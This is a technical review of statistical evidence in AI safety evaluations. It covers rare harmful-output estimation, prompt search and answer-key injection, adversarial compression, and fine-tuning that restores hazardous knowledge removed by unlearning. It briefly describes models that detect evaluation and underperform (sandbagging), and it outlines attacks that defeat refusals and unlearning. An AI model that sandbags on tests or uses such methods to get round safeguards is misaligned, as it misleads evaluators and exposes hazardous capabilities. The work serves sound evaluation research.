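Suppose a skilled team can elicit the behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team tries and fails, the likelihood ratio is $0.1/0.9$, or one in nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without the behaviour to match this, if dangerous models produced it at a rate of 0.001 per prompt and acceptable ones at 0.0005. Better elicitation therefore strengthens a clean result far more efficiently than adding prompts.

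The team's success rate against acceptable models also matters. If the team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, each unsuccessful campaign gives a ratio of two in three. Five in a row are then weaker evidence than one unsuccessful campaign by the more discriminating team. If both rates are 90%, failure provides no evidence. Both rates can be this high when a lenient grader counts harmless answers as harmful, or when the prompt contains the answer. Studies of attacks usually report how often the attack works, which estimates $q_1$, but leave out $q_0$.

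To measure $q_1$, a tester needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the ability. If 18 of 20 campaigns succeed against the control, $q_1$ is about 0.9, and failure against a new model is evidence that the new model lacks the ability. If only one succeeds, the procedure would probably fail whether or not the new model had the ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls, but almost none publish the rate at which their tests succeed on them. The rate $q_0$ is harder to measure because it requires a model that really is acceptable. A tester who can only put an upper limit on $q_0$ can still calculate the minimum strength of the evidence from a clean result.

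The control must also hide its ability about as well as the model under test might. If the control answers everything, ten careless prompts would succeed and the estimate of $q_1$ would be close to 1, which would show little about a model trained to refuse. The estimate will also be too high if the control answers normally while the model under test recognises the evaluation and underperforms.

### When the trials are not independent

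Raising the ratio to the power $n$ assumes that the result of one trial doesn't change the chances in the next. Benchmarks often break this assumption, because their developers make many prompts from a few templates. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the other versions too, so the later refusals add less information than the first. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

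$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of prompts in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of just 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this only as a rough guide. Where the correlation matters, Kaur recommends reporting two confidence intervals for the failure rate: one that counts every prompt as independent, and one that models the correlation directly.

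When testers sample several answers to each prompt, the failure rate per prompt can differ from the rate per answer. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 harmful prompts had produced at least one answer judged worse than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all. In one of the four cases, about half the answers were bad, but the card doesn't give the total number of bad answers. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is what users would experience.

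When a tester adapts each message to the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it runs to a hundred messages. A second trial requires a new operator or a fresh approach. Sandbagging could cause the most serious dependence between trials. If a model detects that it is being evaluated and follows one policy throughout, every answer without the behaviour reflects that policy, so a thousand such answers provide little more evidence than ten.

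### Asking the same question ten thousand times

Counting one answer per prompt also discards information. Two prompts that both lead to a refusal may have very different probabilities of eliciting the behaviour, such as 1 in 50 and 1 in a billion, and repeated sampling can distinguish them.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five small models with safety training. When they took one answer to each request, always choosing the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request, and the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The models' safety ranking also depended on the number of samples.

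An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many answers, even a low error rate matters. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests that a model always refused would get at least one false alarm. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is more accurate than that on ordinary refusals, but some of the rarest harmful answers may be grading errors. Such errors are unlikely to explain the overall finding that these models could still answer many requests that they refused almost every time.

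Small probabilities matter because they add up. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. In general, for prompts with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

A developer therefore needs to know how these probabilities vary across the prompts users will send, including prompts too rare to appear in a small test.

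### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the most dangerous prompts in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They measure the elicitation probability of every test prompt and how fast the highest values grow with the number of prompts.

To do this, they convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the very small values. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a higher score than $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, predicts that for many distributions the top end follows a straight line:

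$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

with $a$ negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst prompt among $n$ should have a score that about one prompt in $n$ exceeds, so they set $S(\psi) = 1/n$, solve for $\psi$ and convert the result back into a probability.

If these scores follow a straight line, the danger can grow quickly as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the top one in 10 prompts has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and the top one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. Here, a hundredfold increase in the number of prompts halves the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts will have a probability of about one in 100, and the worst of 10 million about one in 10, even though none of the thousand test prompts would have looked especially alarming.

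For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each. They then tested four Claude models, using small samples of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability in much larger samples. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within one order of magnitude of the true value.

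Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72% of the forecasts came that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so many of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because a developer who trusts a low forecast may release a model that needs more work. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

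Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance, because a model can calculate that in a single pass. This misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would pass one half. The forecasting method therefore does not seem to depend on using a fixed sentence, although a keyword is only a rough sign that an answer contains useful instructions.

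A more important assumption is that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool, so the deployment differed from the test only in size. In real use, prompts change as people find new uses for a model and as attackers read its replies, adjust their approach and share what works. The experiments did not include adversaries who adapt in this way. The researchers also extrapolated by a factor of about a thousand at most, while a popular service handles billions of queries a day.

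### Measuring what is too rare to count

Jones and colleagues need accurate elicitation probabilities as input, but estimating a probability of about one in 100,000 reliably by repeated sampling takes around a million answers, nearly all of which won't show the behaviour. In 2026, several research groups adapted methods from physics and engineering that focus more of the sampling on answers close to the behaviour and then correct the estimate for that bias. Some of these methods estimate the chance of a rare answer to one fixed prompt, and others estimate the chance that a randomly chosen prompt triggers a given output.

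For a fixed prompt $x$, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model's activations so that it refuses less often, collect $k$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the copy, and estimate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the original model, $Q$ is the altered copy, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the copy gives a harmful answer a thousand times more readily than the original would, that answer counts for a thousandth. The result describes the original model, although the tester needs access to its internals to get it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply the same correction but make the copy by changing the model's weights, and they don't need any examples of the rare behaviour to start from.

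In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample many answers in parallel from the unmodified model. At regular intervals, they group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the behaviour, then copy answers in promising groups and drop some in crowded ones. Each answer carries a weight, and the total weight of a group stays the same, so ten copies of one answer share its original weight. The estimated probability of the behaviour is the total weight of the finished answers that show it. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues instead repeatedly rewrite the end of an answer, favour versions that come closer to the rare behaviour, and then correct for that preference.

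Level-by-level sampling estimates how often random prompts produce a rare behaviour, using only the prompts and the model's answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) build 40-token prompts from random numbers and keep the 10% with the most extreme answers. From these they generate new prompts with answers at least as extreme, and repeat. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for answers of 20,000 tokens or more. After three such levels, about a third of the last set reached that length, so the estimated probability was $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 calls to the model.

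In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) work up through similar levels in the model's activations to estimate how often a random input would make one particular token the model's top choice. They first fit a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then search that distribution for activations that lead to the token. This avoids a slow search through text, but any error in the fitted distribution carries over into the estimate.

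| Method | What it estimates | How it compares with reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | Harmful answer to one prompt | Matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers |
| Altered weights, Yang and colleagues | Specified event in the answer to one prompt | For events rarer than $10^{-7}$ on GPT-2, 95% of estimates fall within about 1.2 orders of magnitude on average |
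| Weighted ensembles, Liu and colleagues | Toxic story or harmful answer to one prompt | Best averages within about 1–4% for a toxic story; 14–26% off for three kinds of harmful request |
| Repeated rewriting, Dorman and colleagues | Unusually hard-to-read story from one prompt | Reaches cases absent from 4.2 million direct samples; probably right to an order of magnitude there |
| Level-by-level sampling, Eshra and colleagues | Very long or repetitive answer to a random prompt | Average of five runs inside the 95% interval from direct sampling in all four comparisons |
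| Activation-based estimates, Parulekar and Liu | One token as top choice for a random input | Less biased than the best earlier method, but with more scatter |

The close agreement for weighted ensembles is partly luck. Their average was within 1% of the reference value for the toxic story, $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. That reference rests on only about 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576 direct samples, so chance alone makes it uncertain by more than a quarter. Individual runs also varied by more than the estimate itself, and the best versions of the method were only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

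Yang and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on such sparse reference counts. They tested more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, down to one in a billion. In their comparison, the method of Dorman and colleagues found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. But the results checked this way come from two small models, and many of the events concern the presence of particular tokens, which is very different from judging whether an answer would help someone cause harm.

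Parulekar and Liu had reference values from more than four billion random inputs, but only for models with one to four layers. Some older methods that search for suitable inputs often found none for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence that the model never produces those tokens. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The better choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. A tester worried about catastrophe may accept false alarms to avoid missing a real danger.

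An estimate that agrees with direct sampling may also not be relevant to actual use. Eshra and colleagues used small language models to turn random numbers into prompts, and changing the small model shifted some results by up to two orders of magnitude. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B ran past 20,000 tokens 54.5% of the time with one set of prompts and 0.93% of the time with another. They offer such figures for comparing models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

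### Frequency in use and absence under search

Ordinary prompts can establish how often a behaviour will appear under expected use if the test has enough independent prompts, the prompts resemble real ones and the grader is reliable. Williams and colleagues show that developers with access to real traffic can come close to meeting these conditions. Outsiders can make rougher estimates from public data. When the same team used an old public collection of ChatGPT conversations, its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data.

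The calculation is not justified if the test prompts differ from the real ones. Kaur notes that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, because the failures may be concentrated on prompts that are rare in the test but common in use. AdvBench and HarmBench, another standard benchmark, look different from ordinary traffic. On a word-based measure, their prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and only 0.057 to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts may resemble real attacks more closely, but there is no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

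Very small changes in wording can matter too. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without asking it to get around any safeguard. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with one of the rewordings. A tester who used only the original wording would almost certainly have found no harmful answers, while a user who happened on that rewording would need about five attempts to get one.

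An attacker determined to get a harmful answer can try many wordings, keep the one that works best and improve it, so the average over ordinary prompts is a poor guide to what the attacker will achieve. Testers can search in the same way, but Jones and colleagues point out that this introduces its own errors. A search may find a prompt so strange that nobody would ever send it. It may also cover the wrong prompts or stop too soon, and so miss one that works.

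## Evidence from prompts found by search

Researchers first searched for prompts that would bring out harmless facts a model had learned. Jiang (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, had models fill in the gap in sentences such as "Obama is a … by profession". A model that gets this wrong may still get "Obama worked as a …" right, so the score with any one wording is only a lower bound on what the model has learned. Jiang raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6% by finding better wordings automatically. *AutoPrompt* (2020) built prompts token by token, keeping the tokens that made right answers more probable.

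These scores are lower bounds only if the knowledge came from the model. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, ran the same kind of search on a network with random weights, which contains no facts, and still got some facts right. The search had learned patterns from its training examples that also held in the test, even though none of those examples appeared there. For instance, an organisation with "football" in its name very likely belongs to FIFA. A simple classifier using only the words in each name, without any language model, got 24.6% of the test facts right. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) found that the best-scoring prompts were those that made the most common answers likely even before a name was filled in.

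An optimised prompt can therefore bring out an ability the model already has or help to supply one. Information injection occurs when the test itself supplies the knowledge it is meant to detect.

### What the tester searches through

*Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates searches over text from searches over "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers that no user can type. Searches over text differ mainly in the access to the model they need.

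A tester who can only send messages can write better instructions or put solved examples in front of a question. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tried solved examples on the WMDP biology questions. One model they tested was Zephyr-7B after treatment with ELM, an unlearning method that trains a model away from words it associates with expertise in a subject. The examples raised the treated model's score from 26.6% to 55.8%; the untreated model scored 65.9%. The examples came from ordinary school and college biology, so they can have revealed very little about hazardous topics, and most of the recovered knowledge must have been in the model already. Several models treated with other methods dropped to just under 25%, about what a model would score by picking the same letter every time, so the examples may just have disrupted their answers.

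Another model can rewrite the prompt. In the version that *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, this second model receives the current prompt and the questions answered incorrectly, then proposes new prompts. The prompt that does best on a validation set goes into the next round. This method requires questions with known answers but no access to the weights. The final score comes from questions not used in the search.

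Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, used this kind of search to find separate instructions for each of five models on eight tasks. The best score rose on every task, and the models' rankings changed a great deal. The rankings before and after had an average correlation of 0.23, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. A test that gives every model the same prompt can therefore under-elicit some models much more than others. Some models also did worse with their new instructions. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each search only once, so chance may explain part of the change in rankings.

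A model that rewrites prompts can easily inject information into them. *GFlowPO* (2026) reports that its optimised prompts spelled out rules that the original instructions had left implicit, which the search had inferred from training examples. Diamant and colleagues had a more serious problem when they let one model write introductions to the WMDP questions that another model had to answer. One introduction mentioned that a common whooping cough vaccine lacks a certain component, and the question asked which one. They could catch answers stated outright but not vaguer hints, and eventually dropped the method.

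Gradient-guided search needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the probability of the desired answer. The program uses the gradient to guess which tokens to replace, tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best, and repeats. The resulting text is often gibberish. Anyone can then type it into the model without having the weights.

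### What a found prompt proves and a failed search does not

Write $p(x)$ for the elicitation probability of prompt $x$. A search tries some set of prompts $S$ and reports the best one, and

$$\max_{x \in S} p(x) \;\le\; \max_{x} p(x).$$

A developer worried about a behaviour wants to know its maximum probability over all possible prompts. If a search finds a prompt that produces the behaviour, the probability under that prompt is a lower bound on this maximum. A failed search leaves the lower bound near zero and gives no upper bound.

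A prompt found by search is stronger evidence than a single sampled answer because the tester can check it. One harmful answer among a million samples may be a grading error, and producing another would take about a million more samples. If a found prompt elicits a harmful answer with probability one half, 20 more samples should give about ten. The tester can then change the question and see whether the answers change with it.

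A failed search can be weak evidence that a model has lost a behaviour, as tests of RMU show. Li and colleagues reported that gradient-guided search did not overcome RMU. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) suspected that the noise RMU adds to the activations was disrupting the search itself. They adapted the search and raised the RMU-treated Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Two years later, Diamant and colleagues applied the adapted search to the same published model and reached only 36.4%. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that RMU had mostly worked.

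A model can even score lower with prompts found by search than with ordinary prompts. Diamant and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B treated with another method, SimNPO, scored 45.6% on the plain questions and 41.4% under the best of three attacks. Testers who report a maximum should therefore include the ordinary prompt among the candidates.

Low scores under attack may also come from general damage. RMU held up well on a second model, Llama-3-8B, which scored 25.0% on the plain questions and 28.1% under the best attack. The hazardous knowledge may well be out of reach, but RMU also cut the model's score on the broad MMLU exam from 60% to 40%, and its score on harmless biology questions closely related to the hazardous ones from 100% to 26%.

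### Could the prefix contain the answers?

Łucki and colleagues searched for a single piece of text to put before every question. They wanted this prefix to make the treated model likely to give the right answers while keeping its activations close to those of the original model. For the search, they used six questions that the original model had answered correctly and the treated one had not, then they tested the prefix on all 1,273 biology questions. They concluded that RMU had hidden the knowledge and the prefix had uncovered it.

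Feng and colleagues dispute this, because a long prefix could hold an answer key. Picking one of four options takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. They estimate that recording the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions would take

$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits.}$$

The prefix had 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000, so it had room for

$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits.}$$

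The prefix could thus, in principle, hold all the information needed for the score.

The real requirement is even smaller, because guessing already gets a quarter of the answers right and the key may contain mistakes. For four equally likely options, information theory puts the minimum for an accuracy $a$ at

$$2 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{3}$$

bits per question. This is zero at 25% accuracy and 2 bits at 100%. At 55% it is about 0.29 bits, or roughly 380 bits for the whole test. The prefix had about four times as much room as it needed.

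But the prefix's capacity to hold the answer key does not show that it contains the key. The search used the answers to six questions, which amount to 12 bits, and had no access to the answers to the other 1,267. The six questions themselves can account for less than half a percentage point of the score. If the prefix contains the rest of the key, the search must have got it from somewhere other than those six answers.

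Shared patterns are one possible source, as with football and FIFA. However, *AutoPrompt* had about a thousand facts of each type to learn from, and six questions reveal very few patterns. Researchers can also add information by comparing many prefixes on the test and publishing the best, but choosing one out of a thousand adds at most ten bits. The original model is another possible source, because it still had the hazardous knowledge and the search tried to match its activations. But the search used those activations only for the six questions, so it is hard to see how they could have supplied answers to more than a thousand others. If the answers came from the treated model's own weights, the prefix did not inject them.

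The bit count therefore shows that the experiment doesn't rule out an answer key, but the count gives little reason to think there was one. More likely, the prefix kept the model from treating the questions as hazardous, as Łucki and colleagues designed it to do, or made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general.

### A prefix for a model with nothing to hide

Feng and colleagues support their argument with another experiment. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had not undergone unlearning, on the biology test until it overfitted, largely memorising the questions and answers. They then used seven of the questions to search for a prefix that worked on this copy. When they put the same prefix before the questions given to the original model, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

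Nobody had suppressed anything in the 1B model, so the prefix cannot have reversed any unlearning. A gain of 14 points on a multiple-choice test is therefore possible without the kind of hidden knowledge that Łucki and colleagues were looking for. Importantly, both their search and this one used a second model that knew the answers.

It's less clear that the prefix gave the 1B model those answers. A model that scores 39.9% may know more biology than its score reflects, perhaps because it handles the format badly. A prefix that helped with this would be eliciting knowledge rather than injecting it. Feng and colleagues could have tested this by using the same seven questions to search for a prefix on a copy that hadn't memorised the answers. If that prefix had worked equally well, the memorised answers would have made no difference. They could also have had the copy memorise only half of the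 test. A prefix that injected answers should help mainly with that half, while one that improved test-taking should help with both. They report neither comparison, so the experiment shows that a prefix can raise a score without undoing unlearning, but not whether the prefix supplied answers or helped the model use what it already knew.

### Right letters and wrong sentences

Łucki and colleagues got their 53.9% by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Feng and colleagues judged the RMU-treated Zephyr-7B on answers in its own words, the same kind of prefix produced only 26.3%.

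If the prefix had made the knowledge generally available, the written answers should have improved too. They didn't, which fits the idea that the prefix mostly helped the model choose answer letters. The model may still have had the knowledge, because recognising a correct option is easier than producing it, and a prefix may restore one ability without the other. Łucki and colleagues saw something similar in conversation. RMU makes a model write gibberish about hazardous topics, and some of their prefixes got it to write normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that best restored the correct letters didn't always restore normal conversation.

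This matters for misuse because someone who wants to make a weapon needs instructions in sentences. The 53.9% is good evidence that the model can still tell correct options from incorrect ones, but much weaker evidence that it could help that person.

The answer format can also change which unlearning method looks better. Feng and colleagues searched for short additions to each question and counted how often these led the model to the right answer. When the right letter only had to be more probable than the other three, RMU and another method, NPO, both lowered the success rate slightly compared with the untreated model. When it had to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, both lowered the rate a lot. With written answers, RMU lowered it but NPO tended to raise it. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators report results for several formats side by side.

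### Making injection harder

A prompt that works on many questions is better evidence than one found for a single question. If a tester searches separately for each multiple-choice question with four options, the prompt needs only two bits of information to point the model to the right letter, and almost any prompt can hold that much. The tester can check by running the same search for a wrong letter. If wrong answers are just as easy to obtain, the successes are not evidence that the model knows the right ones. When testing one prompt on a thousand unseen questions, the tester can also shuffle the options, so that a list of letters in the prompt would no longer match the right answers.

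A short prompt has little room for an answer key. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 hold about 150 bits, below the 380 needed for 55% on the biology test. If a ten-token prefix had given the same result as the 100-token one, an answer key could not have explained it. Feng and colleagues propose that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add.

Asking for open-ended answers makes lucky guesses rare and the test more like actual use, but it doesn't prevent injection, since a prompt can contain a written answer as easily as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Give Me the Facts! (2023)*, a survey, suggests searching for prompts that people can read, which would make planted hints easier to spot.

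### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned the length of the prompt into a measure of memorisation. For a model $M$ and a target text $y$, they define the adversarial compression ratio as

$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where $|\cdot|$ counts tokens and $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly $y$ when it always picks the most probable next token. If a 5-token prompt produces a 20-token sentence, the ratio is 4. If the shortest prompt has 25 tokens, the ratio is 0.8. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text from the training data as memorised when the ratio is above 1, because the prompt is then shorter than the text and the model must have supplied the difference.

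A counting argument supports this rule for random text. Each prompt leads to only one output, and there are about 32,000 times as many 20-token strings as there are shorter prompts, so at most about one 20-token string in 32,000 can have a ratio above 1. In experiments with Pythia, a family of openly documented models, Schwarzschild and colleagues found no shorter prompt for any of 100 random strings, or for any of the sentences they tested from news articles published after the models were trained. By contrast, almost half of a set of famous quotations had a ratio above 1 for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights.

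The measure can detect text that a model no longer produces when asked ordinary questions. Schwarzschild and colleagues taught a small model facts about fictitious authors and then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model could no longer exactly complete any of the answers it was meant to forget, but short prompts still made it produce a considerable share of them.

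A search may miss the shortest prompt, so the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true one. If the best prompt found for a 20-token text has 25 tokens but a 10-token prompt exists, the tester reports 0.8 when the true value is 2. Feng and colleagues therefore treat a high ratio as strong evidence that information remains and a low one as inconclusive. For written answers to the biology questions, they found a median ratio of 2.50 for the untreated Zephyr-7B, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. The information became harder to extract, but at least half of the measured answers still had a ratio above 1.

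### Comparing with text the model cannot know

The counting argument doesn't prevent ordinary sentences from being wrongly classed as memorised, because a good language model can predict much of a sentence it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the ratio on two sports quotations with Llama 2 13B. For the famous hockey line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", they found a 14-token prompt that produced 17 tokens, a ratio of 1.21. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained. That ratio was 1.05, so anyone applying the rule without knowing the remark's date would class it as memorised.

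Part of the explanation is that the basketball prompt reused words from the remark. Cooper and colleagues suggest penalising such overlap. If each reused token counted as one extra prompt token, two would be enough to lower the ratio to $23/24$, or 0.96.

They had also relaxed the criterion for success, because in 11 of 16 runs, prompts that the published software marked as successful failed to reproduce the target when the model generated text. They instead required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token, which guarantees only about a 9% chance of getting the whole 23-token remark. Their example is therefore weaker than an exact reproduction, but it still shows that a ratio slightly above 1 is poor evidence of memorisation.

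Cooper and colleagues' main proposal is to run the same procedure on matched texts that the model can't have seen. Suppose there are $N$ of these controls, and $k$ of them score at least as high as the text under test. The text then gets the value

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+k}{N+1}.$$

If none of 99 controls scores as high as the target, $\hat{p}$ is 0.01. If a tester claims memorisation only at or below that value, the chance of wrongly counting an unseen text of the same kind as memorised is at most 1%. Anything that helps seen and unseen texts equally, such as a prompt that contains the target, also raises the controls' scores, so it doesn't make a false claim more likely. A text that doesn't stand out from the controls may still have been memorised.

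The controls measure how often a procedure succeeds when there is nothing to find, much like Kaur's rate $q_0$. For an unlearned model, the natural control is a reference model that never saw the forget set. If the same search raised both models' scores equally, the unlearned model's gain would be no evidence of leftover knowledge. If only the unlearned model improved, the gain would have to depend on something the reference model lacks. For the RMU experiment, this comparison would be far more informative than counting the bits in the prefix.

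## Evidence from further training

Someone who holds a model's weights may be able to restore a missing ability with a short round of fine-tuning, without searching for the right prompt. Łucki and colleagues recount that the developers of RMU found that further training on the whole forget set restored the hazardous knowledge. But the forget set contains that knowledge, so the model may have learned it again. Later experiments use very little data, or data on other subjects, and look for improvements that such data could hardly have caused.

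### How a recovery test works

A recovery test starts with a model that has the ability. The tester measures its score, suppresses the ability through unlearning or some other treatment, and measures the score again. The tester then fine-tunes the treated model briefly on a small dataset and scores it a third time, on questions whose answers don't appear in that dataset. Ideally, the tester also fine-tunes a reference model in the same way as a control, but most researchers skip this step because of its cost.

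The usual summary is the share of the lost performance that returns. With $A$ for accuracy, it is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{fine-tuned}} - A_{\text{treated}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{treated}}}.$$

Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on the hazardous-biology questions before RMU and 29.9% after it. In one of Łucki and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised the score to 61.6%. This recovered 31.7 of the 34.5 points lost, so $R$ is about 92%.

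### Ten texts about something else

Łucki and colleagues argue that unlearning has failed if a tester can restore much of the lost score by training the model on data that share little or no information with the removed knowledge. They tested the published RMU model, a version of Zephyr-7B they had treated with NPO, and another version they had trained to refuse questions on the hazardous topics.

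The 61.6% came from fine-tuning the RMU model on ten texts from a retain set, which covers subjects such as general biology and does not overlap with the forget set. The same fine-tuning raised the refusal-trained model from 27.9% to 57.0% and the NPO model from 29.5% to 52.7%, restoring 80% and 66% of their lost performance. RMU was therefore easier to reverse than refusal training, the safeguard it is meant to back up. With 1,000 retain-set texts, all three models recovered fully.

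For the RMU model, the gain amounts to about 400 more right answers on 1,273 questions, far more than ten texts on other subjects could teach. When Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the model on five texts from the forget set, its hazardous-biology score rose to 62.4%, while its score on the broad MMLU exam rose only from 57.1% to 58.0%. A general improvement at multiple-choice tests, which remained a possible explanation for the prefix experiments, should also have raised the MMLU score substantially. Most of the knowledge must therefore have been in the weights already.

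Another problem with training on the forget set is that the training texts may contain answers to some test questions. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, addressed this by training and testing on separate facts. They took models treated with RMU and two other methods, trained them on some of the removed facts, and tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first group. For instance, knowing one stranger's birthday doesn't help in guessing another's. The models regained 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. This figure differs from the recovery share defined above because it also counts questions that the treated model could already answer or guess. By Deeb and Roger's measure, Łucki and colleagues' RMU model regained 96%.

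Deeb and Roger also warn against testing unlearning only on facts that researchers taught a model by fine-tuning. Unlearning may look more robust on those facts than on knowledge from the model's original training, which is the kind that matters for most hazards.

### Retraining on a tenth of the facts

The basic design has changed little since 2024. Newer studies compare more unlearning methods, vary the training data more systematically and train for longer.

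Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, removed facts about celebrities from a Llama model with three billion weights. They then retrained it on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. The result depended heavily on the unlearning method. Accuracy on the remaining facts rose from zero to 68.4% after gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the right answers less likely. It rose to 52.6% after RMU, to 18.3% after NPO and to 14.8% after a new method they designed to resist retraining. They argue that the older methods mostly add a mechanism that suppresses the answer and leave intact whatever produced it.

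The lower scores, 14.8% and 18.3%, are not evidence that any knowledge returned. The researchers stopped unlearning when accuracy on the forget set reached 33%, which is apparently what guessing would achieve. If the retrained model just guessed differently from before, it might get about a third of the remaining questions right. The 68.4% score is well above that level. Differences of a few points between methods mean little, because the test sets also seem to have been small. The exact figure, 68.42%, is what 13 right answers out of 19 would give, or 26 out of 38.

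Yang and colleagues also retrained the models on 1,000 examples of ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to celebrities. The Llama model then showed no clear sign of recovery, with accuracy of at most 33.3% for any unlearning method. A Qwen model of the same size reached 63.6% when the unlearning method was gradient ascent. Even training with no harmful purpose can therefore undo some unlearning, depending on the model and the unlearning method.

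### Down to zero and back

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) report the most striking recovery in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, in 100 successive rounds. The model's accuracy on the forget set, which contained GitHub code and abstracts of scientific papers, fell from 78.90% to zero.

Four attempts to bring the behaviour back without further training left accuracy at 0.03% or lower. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely and can undo small changes to them, left it at 0.00%. Including five examples from the forget set in the prompt gave 0.01%, while rewording the input and adding a jailbreak text each gave 0.03%. Fine-tuning then raised accuracy to 78.21%.

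Xu and colleagues almost certainly used the forget set itself for that fine-tuning. It is their standard choice, and in a separate comparison the whole forget set gave a similar result, 79.20%. The model had therefore trained on the same texts that they used to measure its recovery, so the return to 78.21% can't show by itself that anything had survived.

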